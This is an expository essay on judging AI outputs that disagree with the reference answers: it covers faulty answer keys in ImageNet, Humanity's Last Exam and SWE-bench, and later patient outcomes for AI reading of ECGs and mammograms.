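Rathkopf objects that the filter applies the wrong standard, because scientists often want to learn about a phenomenon, and the data are only a means to that end. Aithal and colleagues used synthetic data, so they knew the process that had generated it and could be sure that nothing belonged in the gaps. Scientists studying an unfamiliar phenomenon do not know this, so an output that falls between known cases may be an error or a discovery that the training data happened not to include. A dataset also reflects the choices and instruments of the people who collected it, so an output can resemble the data closely and still be wrong.

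Suppose that a model generates 10,000 candidate materials, of which 9,000 resemble known materials and are sound, 980 are unusual and impossible, and 20 are unusual and real. A filter that removes 95% of the unusual candidates, without regard to which are real, leaves 49 errors and one discovery. It reduces the share of errors from 9.8% to about 0.5%, but it also removes 19 of the 20 discoveries. If scientists examined the 950 rejected candidates, they would find one real material per 50 checks. That may be worth doing if a check takes a minute on a computer, but not if it takes a year in a laboratory.

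Rathkopf would rather judge outputs by what scientists already know about the phenomenon, as biologists do with predicted protein structures. His other example is SEEDS, a system that generates hundreds of possible weather forecasts from a few conventional ones. Warm air is lighter than cold air, so a column of warm air must be taller to produce the same drop in pressure. A forecast may describe impossible weather by breaking this rule, even if its temperatures and pressures are each plausible. The developers could not rule out such forecasts. But a typical set contains 512 forecasts, so each has little influence on the estimated chance of rain, and the developers checked the estimates against past weather.

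This approach avoids penalising an output just for being unlike earlier data, but it still penalises outputs that conflict with accepted knowledge, as some discoveries do. Rathkopf also acknowledges that the checks may be impossible to construct where scientists know too little about the phenomenon, which is where a hidden pattern would be most valuable.

### How unexpected outputs become discoveries

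Some philosophers doubt that machine learning can produce deeply new science, because people use existing concepts to label the data and design the model. Champion replies in *Strong Novelty Regained* that a label can identify a thing without explaining it. For example, a network can learn from a list of places where aftershocks did and did not follow an earthquake, even though nobody fully understands what connects an earthquake to its aftershocks.

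Champion distinguishes several ways a result can be strongly novel. It may overturn a belief, greatly reduce uncertainty about which ideas are worth pursuing, or make people aware of something true they had never considered. It may also change the concepts scientists use, or come from data with little help from existing theory about the phenomenon.

The clearest example of an overturned belief comes from quantum optics. Physicists used a search program to design experiments that entangle particles of light, which means linking their properties. The program could use only two crystals. Each was thought to produce entanglement in three dimensions, so the physicists expected a maximum of 3 × 3 = 9 dimensions, but the program found a design that gave ten. This could easily have been a bug, but the physicists studied the design and found an event they had not counted, in which both crystals emit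 particles at the same time. They could analyse the design part by part, and the search that produced it was not opaque in the way a neural network is.

In the aftershock research, the network predicted where aftershocks would occur, but its output included no reasons. It scored 0.849, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5, while existing theory scored 0.583. Researchers learned from this gap that theory could be much improved, though no one yet knew how. They then examined where the network had predicted aftershocks and found three physical quantities that accounted for nearly all the variation in its predictions.

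Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan went further in making a hidden pattern visible. They trained a model on more than 50,000 arrests in North Carolina to predict which defendants a judge would keep in jail before trial, and found that defendants' photographs accounted for much of the variation in its predictions. To find out what the model was using, they generated pairs of artificial faces that looked as alike as possible but had very different predicted chances of detention. People without expert knowledge then described the differences. The faces with the lower predicted chance of detention were better groomed and, in the annotators' word, "heavy-faced". Other people rated real photographs for these traits, and the ratings confirmed the link. The model's predictions also remained informative after the researchers controlled for every facial trait that earlier studies had identified.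 The discovery concerns how judges behave. It does not show that such defendants are safer to release, or that grooming causes the decisions, which the researchers planned to investigate next.

Novelty alone is weaker evidence. Champion also describes a study that sorted galaxies into ten new classes using 49 measurements and very little existing theory. The sorting method, K-means clustering, returns as many groups as its user requests, even from random numbers. To show that the ten classes are real, astronomers would need to find that the classes also differ in a property not among the 49 measurements.

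## How many recorded errors are really faults in the answer key?

Evaluators record correct outputs as errors far more often because the answer key is wrong than because the system has found a hidden pattern or made a startling move. Researchers have rechecked several well-known benchmarks, the standard question sets on which developers score their systems, to find out how often the key is wrong.

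The share of recorded errors that are really faults in the answer key rises as systems improve. In audits of strong systems, it ranges from about a tenth to more than half.

### Why wrong labels gather among the failures

ImageNet's validation set, which researchers have long used to test image classifiers, contains 50,000 photographs, each with one label from a list of 1,000 classes. Two teams have had people check the labels. In the more thorough check, ReImageNet, annotators drew a box around every noticeable object and named it. They judged 11.1% of the original labels to be wrong.

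*Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) tested 66 classifiers on these photographs and found 1,892 for which every classifier disagreed with the label. The label was wrong in 61% of the cases the annotators could decide.

A classifier is marked wrong if it fails to recognise a dog in a correctly labelled photograph. It is also marked wrong if it recognises a dog in a photograph mislabelled "cat", where it can earn the point only by repeating the labeller's mistake. As classifiers improve, their recorded errors on correctly labelled photographs therefore fall much faster than those on mislabelled ones.

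Guo expresses this as

$$\theta = \frac{\pi c}{f},$$

where $f$ is the share of all photographs that every classifier gets wrong, $\theta$ is the share of those failures that have a wrong label, $\pi$ is the share of wrong labels in the whole set, and $c$ is the share of all wrongly labelled photographs that end up among the failures. (Out of $N$ photographs, $\pi N$ have wrong labels and $c\pi N$ of these are among the failures. Dividing by the total number of failures, $fN$, gives the formula.)

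Here $f$ is 1,892 out of 50,000, or 0.038, so

$$c = \frac{\theta f}{\pi} = \frac{0.61 \times 0.038}{0.111} \approx 0.21.$$

The same reasoning for correctly labelled photographs gives $(1-\theta)f/(1-\pi)$, which is about 0.017. Applied to the whole set, these percentages give roughly the following numbers:

| | Wrong label | Correct label | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All photographs | 5,550 | 44,450 | 50,000 |
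| Photographs that all 66 classifiers got wrong | 1,154 | 738 | 1,892 |
| Share that all 66 got wrong | 21% | 1.7% | 3.8% |

A wrongly labelled photograph was thus about 12 times as likely as a correctly labelled one to defeat every classifier.

Many of the correctly labelled failures were not clear mistakes either. In 26% of the decided cases, the label was right but the photograph showed several things on the list, so a classifier may have named one of the others. Only 11% were correctly labelled photographs of a single object that no classifier could name, which is the kind of case designers of hard tests look for.

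The second relabelling, ReaL, gives higher figures, with wrong labels on 69% of the failures and 15.7% of the whole set. The two relabellings agree on only 86% of photographs, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but both show that wrong labels are more common among the failures than in the whole set.

### Benchmarks made from failures

Designers often build hard benchmarks by keeping the examples that current models get wrong. Guo calls this a failure screen. A mild screen keeps only the ImageNet photographs that one standard network, ResNet-50, gets wrong. It retains a quarter of the photographs, and 28% of those have wrong labels. Adding more classifiers or more attempts makes the screen stricter, and the share of wrong labels grows by a factor of about 1.4 each time the number of remaining photographs halves.

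From this trend, Guo predicted how many mislabeled photographs would pass other screens. The predictions were close for new classifiers on the same photographs, but far off for the rule used to build ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that ResNet-50 networks had misclassified. Guo predicted that 60% of the ImageNet photographs that passed this rule would have wrong labels, but measured 24%.

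ImageNet-A was built by letting the network choose among only 200 of the 1,000 classes. With fewer choices, a network presumably lands on the given label more often, whether that label is right or wrong. Fewer photographs therefore pass the screen, but those that do are no more likely to be mislabelled. When Guo allowed all 1,000 classes, the share of wrong labels was 28%, within four percentage points of the new prediction.

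The published ImageNet-A seems to have no more wrong labels than ImageNet itself. After the screening, its makers had people pick out clear photographs of single objects, which may have removed many bad labels. One annotator, who did not see the models' answers, checked 200 photographs and could not decide about 60 of them. The annotator found wrong labels on 10% of the other 140, but the true figure could be quite different because of the undecided cases.

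The trend predicted too few wrong labels on other collections. CIFAR-10, the set of small photographs that Ilyas and colleagues used, has wrong labels on only 0.8% of its test images, but 7 of the 13 images left after one of Guo's strictest screens were mislabelled. The classifiers in that screen rarely misclassified correctly labelled images, so few of those remained.

Some failures remain even after the labels are corrected. Guo took the 5,735 ImageNet photographs that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers got wrong and tested 36 other models on them. These models averaged 22% accuracy, and about half of their errors were on photographs with wrong labels. On the 444 photographs that both relabellings confirmed as showing only the labelled thing, they still averaged only 44%.

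### Wrong labels that models match

Correcting a key can also lower scores. ImageNet-Hard is a benchmark of images that a well-known model could not classify however the researchers cropped them. About half of its images come from ImageNet, and the key had no correct answer for 32% of those that Guo could check. Guo rescored these images, accepting only labels for things that annotators had found in the image and excluding images that contained nothing on the list of possible labels.

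The corrections barely changed the best model's score, which rose from 64.3% to 65.3%. The model gained points for 26% of its recorded errors but lost them for 13% of its recorded successes, where it had named something that was not there. The gains and losses almost cancelled out because it had nearly twice as many recorded successes as errors.

The faulty key would have made little difference to someone who only wanted the score. It would have mattered much more to an engineer doing error analysis, because about a quarter of the recorded "errors" were correct answers, and the model's mistakes on another 8% of the pictures were not recorded.

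False acceptances can outnumber false rejections. RVL-CDIP is a benchmark of 400,000 scanned pages from lawsuits against American tobacco companies, which models sort into 16 categories such as "letter" and "invoice". In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, Larson and Leach (2026) estimated that about 10.5% of the labels are wrong, yet the best published model disagrees with the labels only 1.2% of the time. If the test pages have wrong labels at the same rate, this model must give the wrong label on at least 9.3% of pages, and a model that sorted every page correctly would score 89.5%, below this model's 98.8%.

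Models can match mistakes like these because the training pages contain similar ones. Larson and Leach found that about 35% of the test pages have a duplicate or near-duplicate among the training pages. The pages also carry identification codes from the lawsuits, and a program that used only features of the codes sorted 69% of pages as labelled. (The original release did not define its categories, so Larson and Leach had to write the definitions, and somebody who drew the line between a letter and a memo elsewhere would get a different error rate.)

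### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2026), in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, describe how the makers collected it. Experts competed for $500,000 in prizes by submitting questions with answers and worked solutions. Several leading models then tried each question, which generally advanced only if they failed. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions for human review. The makers did not expect reviewers to check that each solution was fully accurate.

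This was a failure screen, and a contributor who made a mistake was likely to get through it, since a model that answered correctly would disagree with the contributor. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the answer was wrong in 5% of the attempts and that all of these got through. About 18.6% of attempts got through in total, so Guo's formula gives

$$\theta = \frac{0.05 \times 1}{0.186} \approx 0.27.$$

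A 5% rate of mistakes among the contributors would have become a 27% rate among the questions that reached the reviewers.

Estimates of how many wrong answers remain in the published set vary. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents to search scientific literature, reported that published research directly contradicts 29% of the answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions. According to *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025), the company checked 321 questions with one of its agents and independent experts. The literature supported about half of the answers, and about a fifth depended on interpretation.

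FutureHouse criticised a question about which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002. The official answer is oganesson, but scientists have only ever made a few atoms of it and expect it would be a solid. A model that named a gas found in nature would have been marked wrong.

The exam's makers then ran their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions and estimated that experts disagreed with 18% of the answers. They estimated 15.4% for the whole exam. Much of the gap between 18% and 29% may come from how many experts must object before an answer is rejected. When the makers counted every question that even one expert objected to, their figure rose from 18% to 25%. They defend using several reviewers because one sometimes knew of a decades-old paper that confirmed an answer the others doubted, which means a lone auditor can wrongly reject a correct answer.

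For *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,500 questions. They passed 641 unchanged, revised 1,170, and could not settle the other 689. They changed the question or the answer in 624 cases, a quarter of the exam. Many of the revisions changed only the worked solution, which does not affect scores, so the three-quarters of the exam that did not pass unchanged should not all be counted as faulty.

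On those 624 questions, seven leading models scored 30 to 40 percentage points higher after the revision. On the whole exam they gained about 8 to 12 points, a net reduction of 11% to 15% in each model's recorded errors. Some of that gain may come from clearer questions rather than corrections to the answer key. Zhai and colleagues also used models' repeated attempts as evidence when they looked for faults. Human experts made the final decisions, but reviewers who know which answer the models usually give may be influenced by it.

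Even the revised answers contain mistakes. *The Missing Primitive* (2026), a study of mathematical reasoning, drew 200 questions from those that Zhai and colleagues had passed or revised. Its reviewers discarded 18 as unsuitable and found that the official answers to 15 of the other 182 were wrong. Thirteen were mathematical errors and two were garbled text. After these were corrected, 11 of the strongest model's answers that had been marked wrong were marked right, and none that had been marked right were marked wrong. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that 16 of 99 physics questions from the original exam had incorrect or physically impossible reference answers.

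The makers also announced HLE-Rolling, a version of the exam that they would update regularly to deal with reported faults and add new questions. Scores on different versions would not be directly comparable, since a model may do better on a corrected version simply because more of the answers in the key are right.

These faults make up a larger share of recorded errors as models improve. Suppose that 15% of the official answers are wrong and that a model never matches a wrong one. OpenAI's o1, one of the models that the makers used for screening, scored 8%, so about 16% of its recorded errors would be faults in the key. For a model that scores 75%, the share would be 60%. The highest possible score under these assumptions would be 85%.

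### Tests that reject working code

Software seems easier to score because an evaluator can run it. In SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 repair tasks, a model receives a description of a problem in a real program and has to change the code to fix it. The evaluator then runs tests that the model has not seen. Some check that the problem is gone, others that everything else still works, and the changed code has to pass them all.

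The programmers who originally fixed each problem wrote the tests to check their own solution, so a test may require details of that solution that are not in the description. OpenAI knew of this risk when it released the benchmark in 2024, and had three engineers review each of 1,699 candidate tasks to choose the 500.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review, of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required a particular way of writing the solution. In another 26, the tests checked for features not specified in the description. The remaining 7 had other problems.

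One of the 49 tasks concerns Pylint, a tool for checking Python programs. Part of it, Pyreverse, draws diagrams of a program's structure. Python programmers can note what type of value a variable should hold, for example by writing `a: str` for text. Pyreverse ignored these notes, and the task was to make it show them in its diagrams.

A model might solve this by writing a function that reads the note and passes it to the part that draws the diagram. It could call the function `read_type_hint`, or put the same steps inside an existing function. Either would give the user the right diagram. But the original programmer called the new function `get_annotation`, and the test file begins by importing that name. If the name is missing, Python stops with an import error before the tests check any diagrams. The evaluator records a failure, although the program may do what the description asked for.

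OpenAI also gives an example of a test that covers too much. A programmer had fixed three faults in a mathematical function at once, but the benchmark's description mentions only one of them. Models often fixed that one but failed the tests for the other two.

The 59.4% applies to tasks that a strong model had trouble with, and faulty tasks are concentrated there for the same reason as mislabelled photographs. The 82 faulty tasks are about 16% of all 500, which is a minimum because OpenAI did not review the other 362 in this way. OpenAI has an interest in blaming the tests for its models' failures, but its review also gave reasons to think that the models' scores were too high.

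### Passing a broken test

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. One of them, in the web software Django, required a new setting called `edit_only` that the task description did not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that such a setting had been added around Django 4.1. This change was evidently in its training data, since Django's code and release notes are public.

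OpenAI then tested three models from different companies for signs that they had seen the tasks before. For at least some tasks, each model could reproduce the original programmer's fix or details of the task. When a test requires a name that the task doesn't state, passing can therefore be evidence that a model has memorized the solution, since a more able programmer who had never seen the solution would fail.

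If a model fails 100 of the 500 tasks and the 31 suspicious successes are all among the 82 faulty tasks, the other 51 faulty tasks would account for about half of its failures. Correcting the tests would give the model credit for any valid solutions among those 51, but would not show whether it could have solved the 31 without having seen them.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final judgment that 200 were broken, or 27% of the benchmark. Five engineers also reviewed each task and judged 249, or 34%, to be broken. OpenAI's overall estimate is about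 30%.

Some of these tasks have the opposite fault, with tests so weak that they accept incomplete solutions. The engineers chose this as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agent-based process found it in 4.1%. Weak tests may be easier to overlook because nobody has a reason to complain when a solution passes.

The best score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks, or about 219, are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least 75 of them, because it failed only 144 tasks in total. Those passes may have come from a correct interpretation of an unclear description, a weak test or earlier exposure to the solution, and the score doesn't show which.

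### Novelty or careless scoring?

Almost all the false rejections in these audits come from careless scoring. Zhai and colleagues classified about 90% of the faulty answers they found as incorrect, and most of the rest as incomplete, ambiguous or badly formatted. The mislabelled photographs show ordinary objects that annotators could name. A Pylint repair uses a different function name from the one in the test, but any engineer who read it could see that it works.

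Sometimes it is debatable whether the key was wrong at all. One question that Zhai and colleagues corrected concerns speculative decoding, a way to speed up language models. A draft model proposes each word, and a target model accepts it with probability

$$r = \min\left(1, \frac{P_{\text{target}}}{P_{\text{draft}}}\right),$$

where the two $P$s are the probabilities that the models give to the word. The question asked for the expected acceptance rate when the same model plays both parts. The official answer was slightly less than 1, because computer chips can round the two calculations differently. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, since the two probabilities are equal in theory. That is probably what the question should have meant, but an engineer who had measured the rate on a real machine could defend the original answer.

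None of the audits reports a correct answer that was new to the experts who reviewed it. But they were unlikely to find one, because most benchmark questions have settled answers, and a reviewer who shares the mistaken belief behind an answer key will approve the key. Any new correct answers would more likely be found among the 689 questions that Zhai and colleagues could not settle, though a great many of those are merely vague. The audits therefore show that careless scoring is common, but cannot be used to estimate how rare new correct answers are.

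Humanity's Last Exam deliberately includes questions based on contributors' own experiments, so some answers in its key may be novel. These results are often hard to confirm from published papers. If a contributor's result is correct but contradicts the literature, an auditor who relies on the literature will reject it, and a model that gives the accepted answer will appear to have found an error in the key.

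## Can later events show that the machine was right?

An auditor who doubts an answer key can consult more experts or more of the literature, but both may be wrong in the same way as the key. If a network reports a disease that a trusted test does not find, doctors can also wait, and the patient's later health may help show which was right.

Researchers have checked this against later outcomes for heart tracings and breast scans. In both, patients the machine had apparently flagged by mistake later did worse than patients it had not flagged. This is good evidence that the flags contain information, but weaker evidence that the machine was right about what it reported.

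### Detecting a weak heart from its electrical signals

An electrocardiogram, or ECG, records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. It doesn't measure how well the heart pumps. For that, doctors use an ultrasound scan of the main pumping chamber, from which they calculate the ejection fraction, the share of its blood that the chamber pushes out with each beat:

$$\text{ejection fraction} = \frac{V_{\text{full}} - V_{\text{after beat}}}{V_{\text{full}}}$$

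A chamber that holds 120 ml when full and 50 ml after a beat has an ejection fraction of 58%. Doctors usually regard 50% or more as normal and 40% or less as weak.

Cardiologists knew that some causes of weak pumping leave signs in an ECG, but they could not diagnose weak pumping from the ECG alone (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiography from scientific research to clinical application*). Researchers at the Mayo Clinic trained a network to do so, using ECGs from 35,970 patients who had also had an ultrasound scan within two weeks. They used the scan results as labels. The network receives the ECG as a list of voltages, and its early layers slide small filters along the list to pick out local shapes. The network then produces a score, and the software flags the patient if the score reaches a set threshold.

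Researchers also use the scan as the reference answer when they test the network. If the network flags a problem that the scan doesn't show, doctors call the flag a false positive. But if the problem is real and the scan missed it, counting the flag as an error is a false rejection.

### The false positives who later fell ill

The Mayo researchers published their results in 2019, using an ejection fraction of 35% as the cut-off for weak pumping. *AI Applications in Electrocardiography for Ischemic and Structural Heart Disease* (Kim, Gala and colleagues, 2026) reports that 59% of the false positives had an ejection fraction between 35% and 49%. These patients' hearts were weaker than normal, and the flags counted as errors only because the researchers had set the cut-off at 35%.

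Patients whom the network flagged despite normal scans were about four times as likely to develop weak pumping later as patients with normal scans whom it had not flagged. In a statement from the Mayo Clinic, the cardiologist Paul Friedman said the network was "presumably" identifying subtle electrical changes that come before the muscle weakens. Kim and colleagues likewise suggest that some false positives may be early disease that ultrasound cannot yet show.

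Even if that is right, it applies to a minority of the flags. Kim and colleagues put the risk for flagged patients with normal scans at about 10% over five years, so about 900 of every 1,000 did not develop the condition in that time. If unflagged patients had a quarter of the risk, about 25 of the other 100 cases would be expected at that lower rate. Early detection could therefore explain at most about 75 flags in 1,000.

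### Deaths among people with normal scans

In a more recent study, *Artificial intelligence analysis of the single-lead ECG predicts long-term clinical outcomes*, Alrumayh, Bächtiger and colleagues (2025) recruited people having heart ultrasounds at seven hospital sites in London. They recorded 15 seconds of each person's ECG with a stethoscope that has built-in electrodes, and analysed it with a later version of the Mayo network. They followed the patients for two years and counted deaths and other serious events.

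The network flagged 339 of the 1,007 patients. The scans confirmed weak pumping (40% or less) in 84 of them and contradicted the other 255 flags. Of those 255 patients, 49 had an ejection fraction between 40% and 50%, and 206 had a normal one. The researchers compared these 206 with the 626 unflagged patients whose ejection fraction was also normal:

| Within two years | Flagged (206 people) | Not flagged (626 people) |
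|---|---|---|
| Major event or death | 56 (27.2%) | 75 (11.9%) |
| Death from any cause | 42 (20.4%) | 60 (9.6%) |
| Hospital admission for heart failure | 13 (6.3%) | 6 (0.9%) |

The major events were heart attacks, strokes, brief interruptions of blood flow to the brain, and hospital admissions for heart failure. Most of the difference came from deaths from any cause. The study did not include repeat scans, so it cannot show whether the flagged patients' hearts had weakened. Only 19 people were admitted for heart failure, the outcome closest to what the network was trained to detect.

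### Adjusting for age and other illness

Flagged patients may do badly because they are older or have other diseases. Networks can learn to estimate a person's age from an ECG, so a flag may partly indicate age. Here is an invented example in which the flag makes no difference to anyone's risk once age is known:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 70 or over | 45 of 150 die (30%) | 45 of 150 die (30%) |
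| Under 70 | 2 of 50 die (4%) | 18 of 450 die (4%) |
| Everyone | 47 of 200 die (23.5%) | 63 of 600 die (10.5%) |

Overall, flagged patients die more than twice as often as unflagged patients, but only because more of them are old. Age is a confounder, a factor linked to both the flag and the outcome. The difference disappears among patients of similar age.

With many possible confounders, there are too few patients to compare like with like directly, so researchers use a statistical model. Alrumayh and colleagues used a Cox model, which describes the rate $h(t)$ at which events occur at time $t$ among people who have not yet had one:

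$$h(t) = h_0(t)\,e^{\beta_1 \times \text{flag} + \beta_2 \times \text{age} + \beta_3 \times \text{diabetes} + \cdots}$$

Here $h_0(t)$ is a baseline rate, "flag" is 1 for flagged patients and 0 for others, and the $\beta$ values are those that best fit the data. The adjusted hazard ratio, $e^{\beta_1}$, is the event rate of a flagged patient divided by that of an unflagged patient with the same values for the model's other variables.

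Before adjustment, the hazard ratio for major events or death was 2.52. Adjusting for age, sex, ejection fraction, valve disease, diabetes, kidney disease, cancer and high cholesterol lowered it to 1.71, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.18 to 2.47 in the results table (the abstract gives the lower limit as 1.11). Much of the original difference therefore came from things doctors already knew about these patients.

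A ratio of 1.71 means that about 42% ($0.71/1.71$) of the events among the 206 flagged patients, or about 23 of 56, were beyond what the model would otherwise predict.

Some of those 23 may also have other explanations. The model recorded kidney disease only as present or absent, so it treated mild and severe cases alike. If severe kidney disease alters the ECG more, the flag would partly indicate severity. Alrumayh and colleagues acknowledge that they did not account for the severity of various diseases or for several other ultrasound measurements. But adjusting for ejection fraction would hide some of the network's success if the network was detecting slight weakness within the normal range.

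### What does a later event confirm?

If flagged patients still died more often after perfect adjustment, the network might have detected a heart problem other than the one it flagged. *Specificity of Artificial Intelligence-enhanced Electrocardiography for Cardiovascular Diagnosis and Risk Prediction*, a 2025 study of 233,689 people, tested five ECG models built to detect particular heart conditions, such as weak pumping or a narrowed valve. Each model's score was linked to its own condition, but it was linked about as strongly, or more strongly, to many other heart conditions. The scores also predicted a broad range of future heart disease. A death from valve disease would therefore be poor evidence that a flag for weak pumping had been correct.

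An output can predict illness even when it is certainly wrong. *A comprehensive review of machine learning for heart disease prediction* describes a network trained on more than a million ECGs to tell men from women. Women whose ECGs the network rated as more male had a higher risk of heart failure, heart attack and death from heart disease, even though their ECGs were normal by the usual standards. The network had detected something useful about their hearts but mislabelled it as "male", and their later illnesses did not make that label correct.

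How much an event supports the reported finding depends on how often the event happens without it. If $F$ is the finding and $E$ the event, then among flagged patients

$$P(F \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid F)\,P(F)}{P(E \mid F)\,P(F) + P(E \mid \text{not } F)\,P(\text{not } F)}.$$

Suppose that 20% of flagged patients with normal scans have early heart weakness. Half of them have a major event within two years, and so do 20% of the other patients, because of other illnesses. The overall event rate is then 26%, close to the real 27.2%, but only 38% of the patients with an event had early weakness. If we instead count a second scan that shows weak pumping as the event, and half of the first group but only 2% of the others go on to have one, then 86% of the patients with an event had early weakness.

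A later scan is better evidence that the machine was right than a later death is. *Artificial Intelligence–Enabled ECG Screening for LVSD in LBBB* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used later scans to test a different network on patients with left bundle branch block, a delay in the electrical signal to the left side of the heart. Among patients whose first scan showed an ejection fraction above 40%, an estimated 38% of those the network flagged had a later scan at or below 40%, compared with 8.5% of the rest. The adjusted hazard ratio was 5.16.

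That is a large difference, but part of it may come from how close the patients were to the cut-off. A quarter of the false positives started with an ejection fraction of about 47% or less, and the adjustment did not include this starting value. A small decline, or an ordinary measurement error, could take someone from 42% to 39%. The researchers also relied on scans that doctors had ordered, and doctors are more likely to rescan patients who seem unwell. (Nine of the eleven authors worked for the company that developed the network.)

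Even a clear decline doesn't prove that the weakness was there at the start. A patient with a normal scan in January and a weak heart in December may have had a heart attack in June.

### Breast cancers flagged years before diagnosis

Sweden invites women aged 40 to 74 for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breasts, every two years. Its archives therefore hold images of many women who later developed breast cancer. *Artificial Intelligence Detection Scores in Screening Mammography for Early Breast Cancer Alerts* (Hickman, Gialias and colleagues, 2026) ran three commercial cancer-detection systems on 88,963 stored mammograms from 31,394 women, 12,072 of whom had developed cancer. The systems read the images years after they were taken, so their results could not affect anyone's care.

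The researchers set each system to 90% specificity, so it flagged 10% of the mammograms from women who stayed free of cancer. The systems flagged between 12.7% and 17.0% of the later cancers ten years before diagnosis, and between 19.0% and 19.7% six years before. RSNA's *AI Could Provide 'Early Alert' for Breast Cancer 6 Years in Advance* (2026), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, adds that the best system flagged 39.3% two years before. Fredrik Strand, a senior author, said in the release that about 20% of breast cancers show signs "already visible to AI" around six years before diagnosis.

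That seems too high, because flagging 10% of women at random would also flag 10% of the later cancers. Suppose that a share $s$ of the cancers had a visible sign that always led to a flag, and that the systems flagged the others at the ordinary 10% rate. Then

$$s + 0.1(1 - s) = 0.197,$$

which gives $s \approx 0.11$. So the result would fit visible signs in about 11% of the cancers, not 20%.

The flags may also reflect risk rather than signs of a tumour. For example, women with dense breasts are more likely to develop cancer, and a system could give them higher scores before any tumour exists. *Mammography Study* (Hall, 2026) reports that the researchers did not check whether the scores corresponded to where the cancers later appeared.

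### Was the mark in the right place?

Checking whether the system marked the place where a tumour later appeared is a stricter test than checking only for a later diagnosis. If the system marks a spot in the left breast and a tumour later appears in the right one, the mark was not an early detection of that tumour, even though the woman developed cancer.

*Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* (Ambinder, Paulbeck and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to cancers that radiologists had missed. At the researchers' US institution, an AI system rated each mammogram as low, intermediate or elevated risk and marked suspicious areas. Among 24,427 women, 18 had a cancer that the radiologists missed at screening but that was found within a year. The system had rated 10 of these 18 women's mammograms as intermediate or elevated risk, but it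 had marked the eventual cancer in only 3 of them. In the other 7 it had marked a different part of the breast, so the ratings alone would overstate how many of the missed cancers it had detected.

Chance could explain most of those seven. The system gave 38% of cancer-free mammograms an intermediate or elevated rating, so it would have given about 7 of any 18 women such a rating even if it had detected nothing.

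The 3 out of 18 is not a measure of the system's overall ability. The radiologists could see its marks while they worked, so a correct mark that persuaded them to investigate would have kept a cancer off the list of missed ones. Across all 205 cancers, including those the radiologists found, the system marked the right place in 85%. (The three correct marks had been available to the radiologists too, but did not lead them to recall the women.)

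In the Swiss study *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) tested whether people could see the missed cancers in hindsight. They gave three radiologists 242 mammograms taken before such cancers were diagnosed, mixed with 90 normal ones. The AI system could read only 119 of the 242 because the rest came from incompatible X-ray machines. The radiologists judged that 37 of these 119 needed further investigation and that the other 82 did not. The system scored 51.4% of the 37 at 50 or more out of 100, but only 13.4% of the 82.

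Subelack and colleagues take the second figure as a sign that AI can identify risk where radiologists see nothing. But the system also gave scores that high to 13.4% of a comparison group without breast cancer. At this threshold, there is no evidence that it detected anything the radiologists could not see in hindsight. It did better on the visible cancers, but radiologists had overlooked those, so detecting them was not a novel finding.

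Other studies that considered location were more favourable. A conference abstract in the European Society of Radiology's *Research Presentation Session* reports that a commercial system located nearly 40% of cancers on mammograms taken about a year before radiologists found them. Hologic, which makes mammography equipment, funded that study. AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, reports a Norwegian study in which average scores were higher for breasts that developed cancer four to six years later than for breasts that did not. Comparing the two breasts of the same woman is a good way to control for confounders such as age and family history, but it is a much coarser test than checking the exact spot, because a random choice of breast is right half the time.

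### Early detection and risk prediction

Early detection means finding a disease that is already present, while risk prediction means estimating how likely a person is to develop it. The system in the Swiss study produces a score for each. Its case score expresses confidence that the mammogram shows cancer now. Its risk score uses the woman's age, local cancer rates and features of the image to estimate her chance of a diagnosis within two years.

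Detecting a tumour and estimating the risk of one need different tests. "There is a tumour here" is true or false on the day of the scan, so a tumour found later supports it only if it was probably already there that day. One patient's outcome cannot confirm or refute a 2% risk estimate, but researchers can check it by following 10,000 women who were given that estimate and seeing whether about 200 develop cancer.

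Following patients over time directly tests risk predictions, and some researchers now openly use ECG networks to make them. Desai, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Heart Failure From 12-Lead ECGs Using AI*, analysed 14,126 people from three long-running US studies. People flagged by a combination of ECG models were 10 to 20 times as likely to develop heart failure as those who were not. More importantly, adding the ECG result to a standard risk formula improved the predictions, so the ECG contained information the formula lacked.

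Treating the London flags as warnings of risk would also be more accurate than calling them correct diagnoses. But researchers should choose the outcome and time limit before they look at the results. If any later illness counts as confirming a flag, almost every flag on an elderly patient will eventually seem right.

### The cost of acting on every flag

Some wrong flags are easy and safe to check. In *Multisite, External Validation of an AI-Enabled ECG Algorithm*, a US study of 13,960 people, 30.5% of flagged patients had a low ejection fraction, a sign that the heart is pumping weakly. Scans of flagged patients would therefore find no such weakness in most of them, but ultrasound is harmless, and a single scan shows whether the heart is weak now.

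Repeatedly checking people whose scans are normal costs more. If doctors rescanned 1,000 such patients every year for five years, they would carry out nearly 5,000 scans, or about 50 for each of the 100 or so cases expected from the Mayo figures. Some of these cases would have been diagnosed anyway when the patients developed symptoms.

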